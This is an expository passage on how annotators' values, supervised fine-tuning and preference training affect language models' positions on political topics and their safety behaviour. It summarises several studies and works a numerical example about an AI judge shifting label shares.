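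A more serious form of the objection concerns supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers before preference training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models through both stages using 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting a position, opposing it or neutral. Fine-tuning on one popular set of conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points in one model, mostly early in training. Preference training on two standard datasets then changed the models' positions much less.

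The researchers understate the later changes when they call them minimal to none. One training method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 27 points, although none of the three methods shifted any position on abortion by more than 13.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly differed in style and length and expressed similar values. When the researchers created pairs of answers that took opposite sides on immigration and always marked the supportive one as preferred, DPO raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points and a second method raised it by 15. Reinforcement learning with a reward model hardly changed it, because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

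Annotators' values can have a large effect on a trained model, but only if the responses they compare reflect different values and the training method lets the model change. Zhang and colleagues' work on the Community Alignment dataset is consistent with this. They found that models learned people's varied preferences better from deliberately varied responses than from ordinary ones.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* provides some evidence from much larger models. The team applied only supervised fine-tuning to two Gemini models and compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two sets behaved very similarly on safety tests, including in how often they gave unsafe answers or refused harmless requests. Google DeepMind cautions that this may not hold for other companies' models or future Gemini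 models.

This weakens the case that preference labels determine how safe a model is, but annotators can also influence supervised fine-tuning. In the pirate project, the model learned its voice from the rewritten answers before anyone compared two responses. If the example answers matter most, developers should care even more about who writes and selects them.

AI-generated labels would reduce the effect of recruitment more directly. Suppose half the labels in the first example come from an AI judge that prefers X 90% of the time. X's share then rises from 69% to 79.5% with the 70/30 mix of annotators, and from 48% to 69% with the 40/60 mix. X now scores higher with either mix. But adding the judge to the 40/60 mix has the same effect as recruiting many more people who prefer X, since the 70/30 mix also gives 69% without any AI labels.

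Asking a model judge to answer as different kinds of people doesn't reliably bring its ratings closer to theirs. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 11 models before and after training to follow instructions. Before that training, giving a model a demographic profile brought its ratings closer to those of every group. Afterwards, profiles brought the ratings closer to those of majority groups but moved them further from those of minority groups, mainly when the task was to judge offensiveness.

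The language model that simulated the PRISM-X annotators was poor at picking each person's favourite, but when it held its own conversations, it ranked the four models in the same order as people had overall. Simulated labels may be good enough for choosing the most popular model, but they would be a poor way to find out which people it suits badly.
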